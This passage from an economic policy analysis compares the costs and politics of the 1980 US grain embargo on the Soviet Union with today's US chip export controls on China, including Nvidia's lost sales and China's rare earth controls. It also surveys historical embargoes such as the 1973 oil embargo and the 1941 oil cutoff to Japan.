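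Abbott and colleagues estimated the loss with two models of world trade. In the model where buyers treat grain from all countries as interchangeable, other buyers took about 96 percent of the American grain that the Soviet Union would have bought, and American export earnings fell by $98 million. In the model where buyers are slow to change suppliers, other buyers took only about half. American export prices fell by 4.8 percent for wheat and 2.8 percent for coarse grains, and export earnings fell by $1.25 billion. Both earnings figures leave out grain sold at home, which would also have sold for less. Part of that loss was a gain for other American farmers, who bought the cheaper corn to feed their animals.

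### What the government paid

On the day of the announcement Carter told the Department of Agriculture to protect farmers from the effects. The department dealt first with the grain companies, which had signed contracts to deliver grain to the Soviet Union and had already bought much of it. If they had dumped it on the market, prices would have collapsed. The department took over the contracts, paying the companies roughly what the sales would have brought in, minus their profits.

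The government also bought corn and wheat directly from farmers and paid them more to store grain. In June it told the trading companies they could sell grain from other countries to the Soviet Union, so these firms could earn money from the trade that was replacing American farmers' grain.

Cochrane put the total outlay at $2.5 to 3 billion and expected at least half of it to come back as farmers repaid loans and the government sold its grain, for a net cost of $1.5 billion or less. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, puts the compensation at $2.2 billion. Even $2.2 billion is more than the larger estimate of lost export earnings. The USDA Economic Research Service concluded in 1986 that the support had more than offset the immediate damage. Alex McCalla, who led that study, told Agri-Pulse in 2018 that the embargo "probably helped U.S. farmers" in the medium term.

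Farmers at the time did not feel that the programmes helped them. Local offices ran the programmes badly, and the rules changed while farmers were deciding whether to sell. Cochrane thought this confusion turned many farmers against the embargo as a whole.

### The election

Carter announced the embargo 17 days before the first contest of the presidential election, the caucuses in Iowa, a major corn-growing state. His main Democratic rival, Senator Edward Kennedy, opposed the embargo, but Carter beat him there easily. The public broadly supported the embargo at first. Opinion in the Midwest began to turn against it in early spring, and in August the National Governors Association debated and rejected a resolution calling for its end.

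Ronald Reagan promised during his campaign to end the embargo, arguing that it singled out farmers to bear the cost of a foreign policy. He won 44 states in November, so the farm vote alone did not defeat Carter. Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, three months after taking office and less than sixteen months after it began. He had waited partly because his diplomats feared that lifting it would look weak while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. The troops were still there when the embargo ended, and American farmers had more to do with its end than Soviet actions did.

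### Did American farmers lose their markets for good?

American grain exports collapsed a few years after the embargo, and farm groups blamed it. The table gives rounded annual figures from *International Competition in Agriculture and U.S. Farm Policy*, by Gardner, Atwater and Block (1988). The dollar index measures the dollar's inflation-adjusted value against the currencies of America's trading partners, with 1978–79 set at 100.

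| Marketing year | Dollar index | US grain exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–79 | 100 | 93 |
| 1979–80 (embargo from January) | 99 | 109 |
| 1980–81 (embargo until April) | 101 | 111 |
| 1981–82 | 120 | 108 |
| 1982–83 | 133 | 116 |
| 1983–84 | 139 | 96 |
| 1984–85 | 153 | 95 |
| 1985–86 | 157 | 61 |

American exports grew during the embargo and peaked two years after it. If foreign buyers lost faith in American supply in 1980, many were slow to act on it. But these exports are weaker evidence of buyers' continued confidence than they seem, because rival exporters needed years to clear and plant more land, as Brazil did with soybeans.

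The 1986 study attributed the fall in exports to world recession, high interest rates and the strong dollar. A stronger dollar makes American wheat more expensive in other currencies. Gardner and colleagues cite an estimate that each 1 percent rise in the dollar eventually cuts American wheat exports by 2.5 percent, with almost no effect in the first year. The dollar rose 46 percent against the currencies of wheat importers between 1979 and 1985. Taken at face value, the estimate implies a fall in wheat exports of about 60 percent. Exports actually fell by nearly half, from 1.77 billion bushels in 1981–82 to 915 million in 1985–86, according to Bailey's *The Impact of the Food Security Act of 1985* (1989).

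So the dollar could account for the entire loss. But the economists estimated the dollar's effect from the same years, when other things that hurt exports were also getting worse, and their figure probably includes some of their effects. Gardner himself was disappointed that exports hardly responded when the dollar fell by 23 percent in 1985–86, though it had not fallen against the currencies of the main rival exporters, Canada, Australia and Argentina.

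### How support for farmers raised the price of American grain

Some critics of the 1986 study accepted most of its findings but thought it had missed how they were connected. One of them, Bookins, the head of a consulting firm, argued in *Carol Bookins on The Embargo Study* that the embargo did its lasting damage through the aid Washington gave farmers to compensate for it.

The main instrument was the loan rate. A farmer could borrow from the government at a set price per bushel, with the grain as security. If the market price rose above the loan rate, the farmer repaid the loan and sold the grain. If it stayed below, the farmer kept the money and the government took the grain. No farmer would sell for much less than the loan rate, so it became a floor under the American price. Because the United States was by far the largest exporter, the loan rate also held up the world price. This created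 what economists called a price umbrella, which let farmers in other countries sell just below the loan rate.

After the embargo the government raised the wheat loan rate from $2.35 a bushel to $3.20, by Bookins's account. Congress also raised the target price, a second guarantee that paid farmers the difference when market prices fell below it. Its 1981 farm law started from these higher figures and set a minimum loan rate of $3.55 for the 1982 crop. The dollar was rising by then. Normally the dollar price of wheat falls when the dollar rises, so foreign buyers notice little change. The loan rate stopped the price from falling, so foreign buyers paid the full increase in their own currencies, and unsold American grain went into government stores.

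The 1986 study argued in response that Congress would have raised the loan rate anyway to keep up with inflation. Bookins doubted that Congress would have raised the $2.35 rate by more than half in one law. But American consumer prices rose by about 59 percent between 1977, when Congress set that rate, and 1982. Adjusting for inflation alone would have raised the rate to about $3.74, above the $3.55 Congress chose. The embargo probably brought the increase forward by a year or two, but it is less likely to have caused it.

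Supports were also high because nearly everyone expected food to become scarce. John Block, Reagan's first agriculture secretary and a contributor to the Gardner volume, recalled a November 1980 *Wall Street Journal* article predicting that food would be to the 1980s what oil had been to the 1970s. Congress had much the same expectation when it wrote rising support prices into the 1981 law, but market prices then fell.

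Economists could test the umbrella argument after the Food Security Act of 1985 let the loan rate fall sharply and subsidised some exports. Wheat exports rose 75 percent in two years. Bailey simulated the world wheat market with and without each change, and attributed about half of the recovery to the act and about 40 percent to bad harvests and policy changes in the Soviet Union and China. Price evidently mattered a great deal to buyers. Even the Soviet Union, which had more reason than anyone to distrust American supply, came back. The test is not clean, because the subsidies in effect paid buyers to return.

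### The charge of unreliability

The farm lobby's explanation was that buyers had stopped trusting the United States. H. B. Atwater, a food company executive who also contributed to the Gardner volume, thought the embargoes had made the country look like an unreliable supplier, given newcomers such as Brazil a way into the market, and upset its established business with the Soviet Union. Block pointed to a worldwide drive for self-sufficiency in food. He had seen Saudi Arabia paying its farmers $1,000 a tonne for wheat, nine times the American export price of around $108. The Saudi government evidently cared a great deal about not depending on imports, but the American embargo on the Soviet Union was only one of several possible reasons.

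Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues (2018) had thirty more years of data for *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*. American wheat exports had never again approached their 1981 peak of 48 million tonnes, although the dollar had since risen and fallen several times and the 1985 act had sharply cut loan rates. Corn exports had passed their 1979 level only once, by a million tonnes. Zulauf and colleagues ask whether the embargoes and export bans of the 1970s and 1980 did more harm than the 1986 study allowed.

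The export data are not enough to determine whether the 1980 embargo caused a lasting loss of trust in American suppliers. Such a loss should appear in all three crops at about the same time, and it does not. The American share of world soybean exports began falling after 1976, before the embargo. Corn's share fell fastest between 2007 and 2011, when American ethanol plants were buying much of the crop. Corn exports have since gone well past the old record, in 2020–21 and again more recently.

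| Explanation for the lost exports | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dollar and recession | Exports fell as the dollar rose, by about as much as estimates imply | Exports did not recover promptly when the dollar fell |
| High American support prices | Exports recovered when the 1985 act cut them | They might have risen without the embargo |
| Distrust of American supply | Importers sought self-sufficiency; wheat exports never regained their peak | Exports peaked after the embargo; the timing differs by crop |

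The strong dollar and high support prices caused most of the damage, and each made the other's effect worse. Distrust probably reduced sales too, chiefly in the Soviet market, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes. Farmers remained convinced that the embargo had hurt them. When China put tariffs on American soybeans, a Kansas farmer interviewed for KCUR's *Farmers Say Current Trade War Mirrors 1980 Russian Grain Embargo* (2018) cited the 1980 embargo as an example of what happens when export markets shift.

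### Nvidia's lost sales

China, including Hong Kong, provided $17 billion, or about 13 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer use. It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. AMD, its main American rival, estimated its loss on a similar chip at about $800 million.

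The write-downs were so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China alone, and nobody else wanted a deliberately slowed chip when faster ones were on sale. Nvidia can sell most of its other products elsewhere, just as a grain exporter can send an embargoed cargo of corn to Mexico. A government therefore harms its own producer more by approving a special product for the target country and then banning it than by banning the ordinary product from the start.

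Nvidia has since done very well without China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of company filings.

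Without the controls, Chinese customers might have bought 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre products, worth about $16 billion in the October quarter. Nvidia's total revenue in that quarter was nearly $20 billion higher than in the previous one.

### Why the shortage matters

The $16 billion is an upper limit on the loss in sales, because Nvidia does not have spare chips to send to China. It can make only as many as TSMC's factories and the memory makers allow, and other customers are waiting. Let P be the price a Chinese buyer would pay for a chip, P′ the price another buyer pays, c the cost of making it, and s the share of withheld chips that other buyers take. The producer's loss on each withheld chip is

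loss = (P − c) − s × (P′ − c)

How much export controls cost Nvidia depends on how many of the withheld chips other buyers take. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If other buyers take every withheld chip at the same price, Nvidia loses nothing. If they take four-fifths, it loses an average of $6,000 in profit per withheld chip. If they take none, it loses $30,000 per chip, or $30 billion on a million chips.

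As with corn in 1980, there may be a hidden loss, because Nvidia could charge everyone more if Chinese companies could bid for the same limited supply. The buyers who gain from their absence are mostly American, as were the livestock farmers who gained from cheaper corn. Large cloud and internet companies bought $60 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, and each chip not sold to China shortens their wait. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, have campaigned for tighter controls, citing national security, and they also compete with Chinese developers for the chips.

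The shortage looks likely to continue through 2027. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reported that in August Nvidia forecast a 70 percent rise in revenue for its next financial year and warned of memory shortages. The shortage would end if memory makers caught up with demand or if the big buyers cut their spending, and spending could fall quickly. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose in a single quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, about thirteen times the cost of everything it sold in that quarter. If orders fell, Nvidia would have to pay for components it could not use, and Chinese customers would become much more valuable to it.

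Grain went from expected scarcity to glut within about two years of that *Wall Street Journal* article. A chip control that costs domestic producers almost nothing today could likewise become expensive without any change in the rules. Signs of a chip glut would be shorter delivery times, falling rental prices for computing power and discounts on Nvidia's chips. A government that wants to keep the controls during a glut should expect much heavier lobbying than it faces now.

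### Equipment makers and other suppliers

Companies that make chipmaking machines depend on China much more than Nvidia does. In October 2022 Lam Research, one of the three largest American toolmakers, warned that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales the next year. China's share of its revenue fell from 31 percent in the year to June 2022 to 26 percent a year later. It then jumped to 42 percent, as Chinese factories bought older machines that the controls did not cover and stocked up in case the controls were extended. Applied Materials and KLA, the other two, saw similar jumps.

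The controls raised these companies' sales before reducing them, because customers stockpiled machines ahead of expected bans. Sales fall when the stockpiling stops or a new rule covers the older machines. The loss tends to last, because a factory that has installed a Japanese or Chinese machine will keep it for years.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, compared American companies that had supplied newly restricted Chinese customers with similar companies that had not. After the controls, the suppliers' shares did worse than the rest of the market, and they lost about $130 billion in combined market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and number of employees also fell. The suppliers cut ties with some Chinese customers that no rule covered, and there was little sign that they found replacements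 in the United States or friendly countries.

These findings describe the years before the boom in AI spending and cover suppliers of all kinds, many of which sold goods that were not scarce. They are a good guide to what the controls cost an ordinary supplier, but not to what they cost Nvidia today. Share prices also reflect what investors expected on the day, and investors were wrong about several of these firms. Many other things move share prices too. Nvidia's market value has fallen by more than $2 trillion since its peak in October 2026, ABC News reports, during an uproar over smuggled chips.

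### Would lost sales starve research?

Chip companies argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps America ahead. Boston Consulting Group made the same argument in 2020, forecasting that a complete ban on selling chips to China would cost American semiconductor companies 37 percent of their revenue and force deep cuts in research. It assumed that research spending rises and falls with sales.

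The assumption clearly does not hold for Nvidia at present. Its operating expenses, which include all its research, rose 57 percent in a year to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, when it had almost no sales in China. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses. More profit from China would probably have gone to shareholders too. Nvidia's research is limited by how many engineers it can hire and how fast they can work, not by money.

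The argument is stronger for the toolmakers. China has provided a quarter to two-fifths of their revenue, they have fewer customers elsewhere, and each new generation of machine costs more to develop. They are also busy now because memory makers everywhere are expanding. But in a downturn, they would lack the Chinese orders that would otherwise have funded some of their research.

The other half of the argument is that the controls give Huawei its home market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Developers now write software for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei may one day sell them abroad.

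The usual reply is that Huawei could not supply a larger market. It is short of memory and already sells every chip it can make, so extra customers raise its prices but barely increase its output. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, about what Nvidia brings in every ten days. Beijing also discourages purchases of Nvidia chips for its own reasons, so lifting the controls would return only part of the market to Nvidia.

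That reply is sound for 2026 and 2027. It weakens later in the decade if Chinese memory makers learn to produce in volume, because Huawei would then have both the chips and several years of software written for them. Nvidia's warning is like that of the soybean growers, whose Brazilian rivals took decades to overtake them, so Nvidia's current profits are not evidence against it. Even so, the damage would come from Beijing's policy as much as Washington's. The sales Nvidia could recover if the market reopened now would also give Chinese developers the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them.

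### Many farmers and a few rich firms

By the 1980s only about 2 percent of Americans lived on farms, but Block pointed out that a quarter of the population was rural and that rural areas held three-quarters of the country's local governments. Every farm state also has two senators. In the discussion printed with Gardner's paper, James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, added that Iowa votes early in presidential elections. Farmers also had a sympathetic case, since many were in debt and none had chosen the quarrel with Moscow.

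Farmers used their influence to get compensation within days, an end to the embargo within sixteen months, and lasting protection through the 1985 farm law, which discourages presidents from using agricultural embargoes in foreign policy.

Chip firms have no such political base. Nvidia is the most profitable company in the business, and senators are unlikely to ask voters to sympathize with it or taxpayers to compensate it. Its shareholders are spread across the country, but few think of themselves as chip producers. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggled chips on 3 December 2026, he said he believed smuggling was happening and that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Both parties attacked him. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny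 over AI and national security*).

Nvidia instead exerts its influence through the White House. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told the senators President Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November. Huang also said Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The administration soon lifted its halt on H20 exports, and a few months later the president opened the way for exports of the far better H200. Because export licences need no vote in Congress, a single company with access to the president can win in weeks the kind of policy change that farmers needed a national election to get.

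The chip firms' concessions are easier to undo than the farmers' because they rest on the views of one president, while the farmers' were written into law with support from both parties. Congress may still tighten the chip controls through the annual defence bill. Beijing can use election returns to judge American farm politics, but it will find it harder to judge how long the chip controls will last, because that depends on an unresolved contest between the White House and Congress.

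## From shortage to concession: when withholding supplies has changed policy

The 1980 grain embargo did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, but other governments have made concessions when a supplier withheld goods. The size of the shortage explains part of the difference, but the sender's demands and the target's alternatives usually matter more.

### How often sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg produced the best-known count of sanctions successes. It covers 204 episodes since the First World War, including cuts in aid and finance as well as trade bans. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed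 at least a 3 on both.

| What the sender wanted | Episodes | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A new government or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| An end to a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| A weaker military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| **All** | **204** | **70** | **34%** |

Small demands, such as releasing prisoners, worked about half the time. Demands to stop a military campaign, as in Afghanistan, worked least often, though 19 episodes is a small sample.

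The political scientist Robert Pape thought the count far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reexamined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases. He argued that military force had decided 18 of them. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not really sanctions cases, and 3 could not be determined. That left 5 successes, or about 4 percent. Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone, and that a tool can matter without being decisive. Both have a point, because Pape was asking whether sanctions work by themselves and Elliott whether they contribute. Pape's figure is the better guide to whether withholding chips could by itself make Beijing give up something important.

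Both counts probably understate how often the threat of a cutoff works. In 1975 South Korea was planning to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Washington threatened South Korea's nuclear financing and the wider relationship between the two countries, and Seoul cancelled the purchase. Hufbauer and colleagues found this case, but threats made in private may leave no record. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that targets of American pressure conceded more often when threatened than after Washington carried out the threat.

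Counting only the embargoes that were imposed can greatly distort the success rate. Suppose senders threaten 100 targets and 50 give way at once. The other 50 face an embargo, and 10 of them give way later. A historian who lists only embargoes will report a success rate of 20 percent, although the pressure worked in 60 percent of cases. Most of the listed embargoes are against governments that had already heard the threat and decided they could bear an embargo.

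### Food aid to India, 1965–67

India depended on American wheat in the mid-1960s, which Washington sold for rupees that India could print. When a four-year supply agreement ran out in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson refused to sign another. He approved shipments a few weeks or months at a time, a policy his officials called the "short tether". The monsoon failed that year and the next. India's grain harvest fell from about 89 million tonnes to 72 million, and in 1966 the country imported about 10 million tonnes, most of it American. It had too little foreign currency to buy that much anywhere else.

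Johnson wanted India to spend more on farming and less on heavy industry, use more fertiliser and pay farmers better prices. He also wanted Indian leaders to stop criticising the war in Vietnam.

Johnson got the farm policy he wanted. India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, agreed a programme with the American agriculture secretary in Rome in November 1965, and the Indian government adopted it. But Subramaniam had already been arguing for much the same programme against colleagues who preferred steel mills, and the American pressure helped him win. Hufbauer and colleagues count the case as a success, which is fair if one allows for the support Johnson had from an important part of the Indian government.

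Johnson got nothing from India on Vietnam. In July 1966, during a second drought, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi signed a statement in Moscow calling for an end to American bombing. Johnson was furious and held up shipments again that autumn. No faction in Delhi wanted to be seen changing its foreign policy in exchange for wheat. Robert Paarlberg, who judged the 1980 grain embargo a failure, paired it with the Indian case in a 1985 book, in two chapters both titled *Testing Food Power*.

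India's leaders also concluded that they should not depend on American wheat. They imported high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico in 1966, and by 1970 the wheat crop had grown from about 12 million tonnes to about 20 million. At the end of 1971 India stopped taking American wheat on concessional terms. Johnson had asked India to become able to feed itself, so this was partly his success, but it also meant that later presidents could not use wheat shipments to put pressure on India as he had.

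### The Arab oil embargo, 1973–74

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On 17 October Arab oil producers agreed to cut output every month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. Three days later, after Washington announced $2.2 billion in arms for Israel, Saudi Arabia banned oil shipments to the United States. Most Arab producers imposed the same ban and extended it to the Netherlands.

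The ban on particular countries did little by itself. Oil is mostly fungible, and the international companies controlled the tankers. They sent more Iranian and Nigerian oil to the embargoed countries and more Arab oil to everyone else, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. Shell and Total had used the same kind of swap to supply Rhodesia. The oil economist Morris Adelman argued for years afterwards that the ban had meant nothing and only the cut in production had hurt.

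In *The Prize* (1991), Daniel Yergin puts Arab oil output at 20.8 million barrels a day in early October 1973 and 15.8 million in December. Other producers added 600,000, replacing 12 percent of the loss and leaving the non-communist world short of about 9 percent of its oil. The price rose from $2.90 a barrel before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974, according to *Do Export Controls Pay Off in the Long Term*, and the Western economies went into their worst slump since the 1930s.

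That pressure fell on both friends and enemies, and most of the countries that gave way were not the main target. On 6 November the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation and recognised the legitimate rights of the Palestinians. Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, issued a similar statement on 22 November and hinted that it might reconsider its relations with Israel. The Arab producers rewarded both with easier supplies, though they kept their embargo on the Netherlands. These concessions were real but only verbal, and neither Europe nor Japan could make Israel withdraw.

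The United States could have put more pressure on Israel but did not change sides. *Do Export Controls Pay Off in the Long Term* attributes this to Washington's greater worry about a confrontation with the Soviet Union in the Middle East and to Henry Kissinger's control of foreign policy. Kissinger did negotiate an Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal in January 1974, and the embargo probably made him hurry, but Egypt's president wanted the agreement for his own reasons. The producers lifted the embargo in March, when Israel still held most of the disputed land.

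They kept the price. The producers' largest gain was the money, which they had not demanded from anyone as a concession.

### The oil cutoff of Japan, 1941

The American cutoff of oil to Japan in 1941 caused a much worse shortage. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, so Japan needed a licence to release the money for any purchase. Britain and the Dutch East Indies, the other possible suppliers, followed, and Japan could replace almost none of the lost oil.

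Roosevelt seems not to have intended a complete ban, which he had worried would push Japan into seizing the Dutch oilfields. Irvine Anderson's *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan* (1975) describes how officials below him never released the funds, which turned licensing into an embargo. By the time Roosevelt understood this, in early September, restoring the oil would have looked like weakness.

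The pressure did lead Japan to offer, on 20 November, to move its troops out of southern Indochina, which would have reversed the step that set off the freeze. In return, it wanted the United States to supply it with oil again and stop helping China. The American reply of 26 November asked Japan to leave Indochina and also China, where it had been at war for more than four years. Japan's navy expected its oil reserves to last about eighteen months of fighting, and those reserves shrank with every month of talks. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and then took the Dutch oilfields.

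The earlier sum on concessions compared giving way with waiting. Japan had another choice, and adding it changes the result. As before, L is the yearly loss from the shortage, T the number of years it would last, C the cost of the concession, and p and q the chances that supply returns if the target concedes or refuses. Let W be what the target expects a war to cost it. Then:

- conceding costs C + (1 − p) × L × T
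- waiting costs (1 − q) × L × T
- fighting costs W

In this example, C is 12 and W is 20, in the same unit, while p is 0.7 and q is 0.1. If the whole shortage, L × T, is worth 10, the target loses 9 by waiting and 15 by conceding, so it waits. If the shortage is worth 25, the target loses 22.5 by waiting, 19.5 by conceding and 20 by fighting, so it concedes. At 40, it loses 36 by waiting, 24 by conceding and 20 by fighting, so it fights. A harsher embargo increases the loss from both waiting and conceding, because the target doubts that the sender will restore supply even if it concedes. The loss from war stays the same. The embargo in this example therefore works only when the shortage is worth between 20 and about 27.

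The numbers are invented, and Japan's leaders badly misjudged W. But the calculation shows why a sender that withholds something vital should make modest demands and be believed when it promises to restore supply. In 1941 Washington made large demands and did not convince Japan that it would restore supply.

Like the oil Japan imported, chips have few alternative sellers. But a chip shortage does not immobilise a navy, and the supply would be hard to seize. A captured chip factory in Taiwan would soon stop without foreign machines, parts and engineers, while captured oil wells could resume production within months.

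### China's rare earth controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It did not ban exports, but officials processed applications slowly, and Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago sport-utility plant for a week that month for lack of magnets, which can cost only a few dollars each. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines.

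Licensing has several advantages over a ban for the country that uses it. Officials can adjust it from week to week and ease it without announcing a retreat. They also learn who needs what. *Rocks vs. Chips* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), written just before the April controls, describes how Beijing had used earlier licences for gallium, germanium and graphite to map where exports went and which industries they affected. A licence also makes the promise of restored supply (p in the sum above) easy to believe, because an official can approve a shipment the next morning. *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* (Camba, 2025) adds that China could restrict the flow without declaring an embargo. China has about 90 percent of the world's rare earth refining, a much stronger position than Arab producers had in oil.

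Washington retaliated in late May 2025 by stopping sales to China of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. After talks in London in June, Beijing issued licences faster, and in early July Washington let the software sales resume. Among the bargains over chip technology, this one has the clearest terms on both sides.

The quarrel started again in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, which extended American restrictions on a blacklisted company to any company that it and other listed firms owned by half or more. Ten days later Beijing announced licences for more rare earths, processing technology and magnet parts. It also claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or equipment, much as Washington's foreign direct product rule claims authority over chips made with American tools. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in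 Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms, of which these were the main ones:

| Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|
| Suspend the affiliates rule for one year | Suspend the October rare earth controls |
| Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for one year | Drop the retaliation for those measures |
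| Take 10 percentage points off the tariffs linked to the drug fentanyl | Stop shipping certain drug-making chemicals to North America |
| Keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended | Suspend its retaliatory tariffs; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
| | Buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 |

The Washington law firm Wiley states in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* that Washington suspended the affiliates rule in return for the delay of the October controls. Both governments mostly gave up restrictions they had imposed in the previous few weeks. The affiliates rule was six weeks old when the suspension took effect, and most of the October rare earth rules had not yet come into force. The threat of the October rules was enough to win a concession before they became an embargo. Such truces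 may lead to more controls, because governments have a reason to write new restrictions if they can trade them away later.

China's promise to buy soybeans also mostly restored earlier trade. The promised 25 million tonnes is roughly half of annual US soybean exports, and China was already buying about half before the dispute.

How much Washington gave up depends on how one values the affiliates rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that suspending it would mean only 245 fewer licence applications in the year. That figure leaves out sales that companies would have dropped instead of applying, and the rule would also have closed a common loophole, buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Washington may also have made concessions that do not appear in any list of terms. In July 2025 the Financial Times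 reported that the Commerce Department was holding back new restrictions to protect the trade talks. If so, it held back for fear of losing magnets.

Beijing suspended only the clause barring gallium, germanium and antimony sales to American buyers in general. The April licensing rules stayed in force, and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) confirms that a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military did too. China was using civilian supplies to bargain while continuing to deny supplies to the military.

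### Whether the mineral weapon wears out

Many analysts think China weakens this kind of leverage by using it. Camba (2026) makes the fullest case in *The Burn and the Choke*, arguing that rare earth pressure is strongest on the first day, because high prices and alarmed governments then lead to new mines and refineries. Projects are under way in Canada, Australia, Norway and the United States, and Camba expects them to weaken China's position considerably if they open as planned by the early 2030s. Chip controls, by contrast, keep their force because each new generation of American chips raises the level China has to reach. The Carnegie Endowment likewise expected China's willingness to use minerals as leverage to set off changes that would gradually reduce their value.

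Japan's experience after 2010 supports about half of this. Japan found other sources of neodymium, but it had still not replaced Chinese dysprosium when Beijing cut supplies again in 2026. Camba grants that the heavy rare earths will take longer to replace, and these give China the most leverage. The early 2030s are also a long way off for a politician, since leverage that lasts until 2032 would cover the rest of Trump's term and most of his successor's.

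The waste argument also leaves out what happens if Beijing holds back. After 2010, and certainly after April 2025, other governments had decided to build their own supply whether or not China cut them off again. If China's leverage is shrinking anyway, Beijing has a reason to use it while it still works. Licensing also slows the loss, because officials can release enough material to keep factories running and make new mines look like a poor investment.

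One of Camba's supporting points is doubtful. The price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in China rose about 40 percent in August 2025, to $88,000 a tonne, which Camba takes as a sign that export controls also hurt Chinese magnet makers. Limiting exports normally leaves more of a material at home and lowers its price there. Hoarding by traders, which Camba mentions, could temporarily raise the price instead, but so could causes unrelated to the controls.

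The claim that chip controls don't lose their effect over time is weaker than it looked in January 2026. Camba cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing power, too little to matter. Later estimates put the share at about a third, not counting rented chips. Huawei is also building chips for the same reason Australia is opening refineries, though Huawei has to catch up with technology that keeps advancing and Australia does not. Chip controls therefore work for longer as a way to deny supplies, but this doesn't show whether Washington can use them to win concessions.

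### The H20 and the H200 as bargaining counters

Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the same month China first required licences for rare earth exports, and reversed the halt about three months later. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that nobody was trading chips for rare earths. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of the agreement on magnets, and Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the reversal, so the officials may have been presenting a commercial decision as a bargain. Either way, Washington regained access to magnets that China had exported freely until April.

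In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. The H200 arrangement came after the Busan summit. ABC News reports that Trump said he and Xi Jinping had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips at the summit, though not the more advanced Blackwell. In December Trump allowed H200 sales to China, with Washington to receive 25 percent, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips therefore travelled through the United States, where the government could collect the money as an import tariff.

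Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, then pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing was reluctant to accept Nvidia's chips. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over supposed security risks in the H20, soon after Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Technopolis News reports that China later refused most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China chose to build demand for Chinese chips instead of relying on better ones from Nvidia.

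Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in its third quarter, or 2 percent of its revenue, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At a guessed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s. China's shortfall in 2026 was 1.4 million H100-equivalents. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was not counting on any more such sales.

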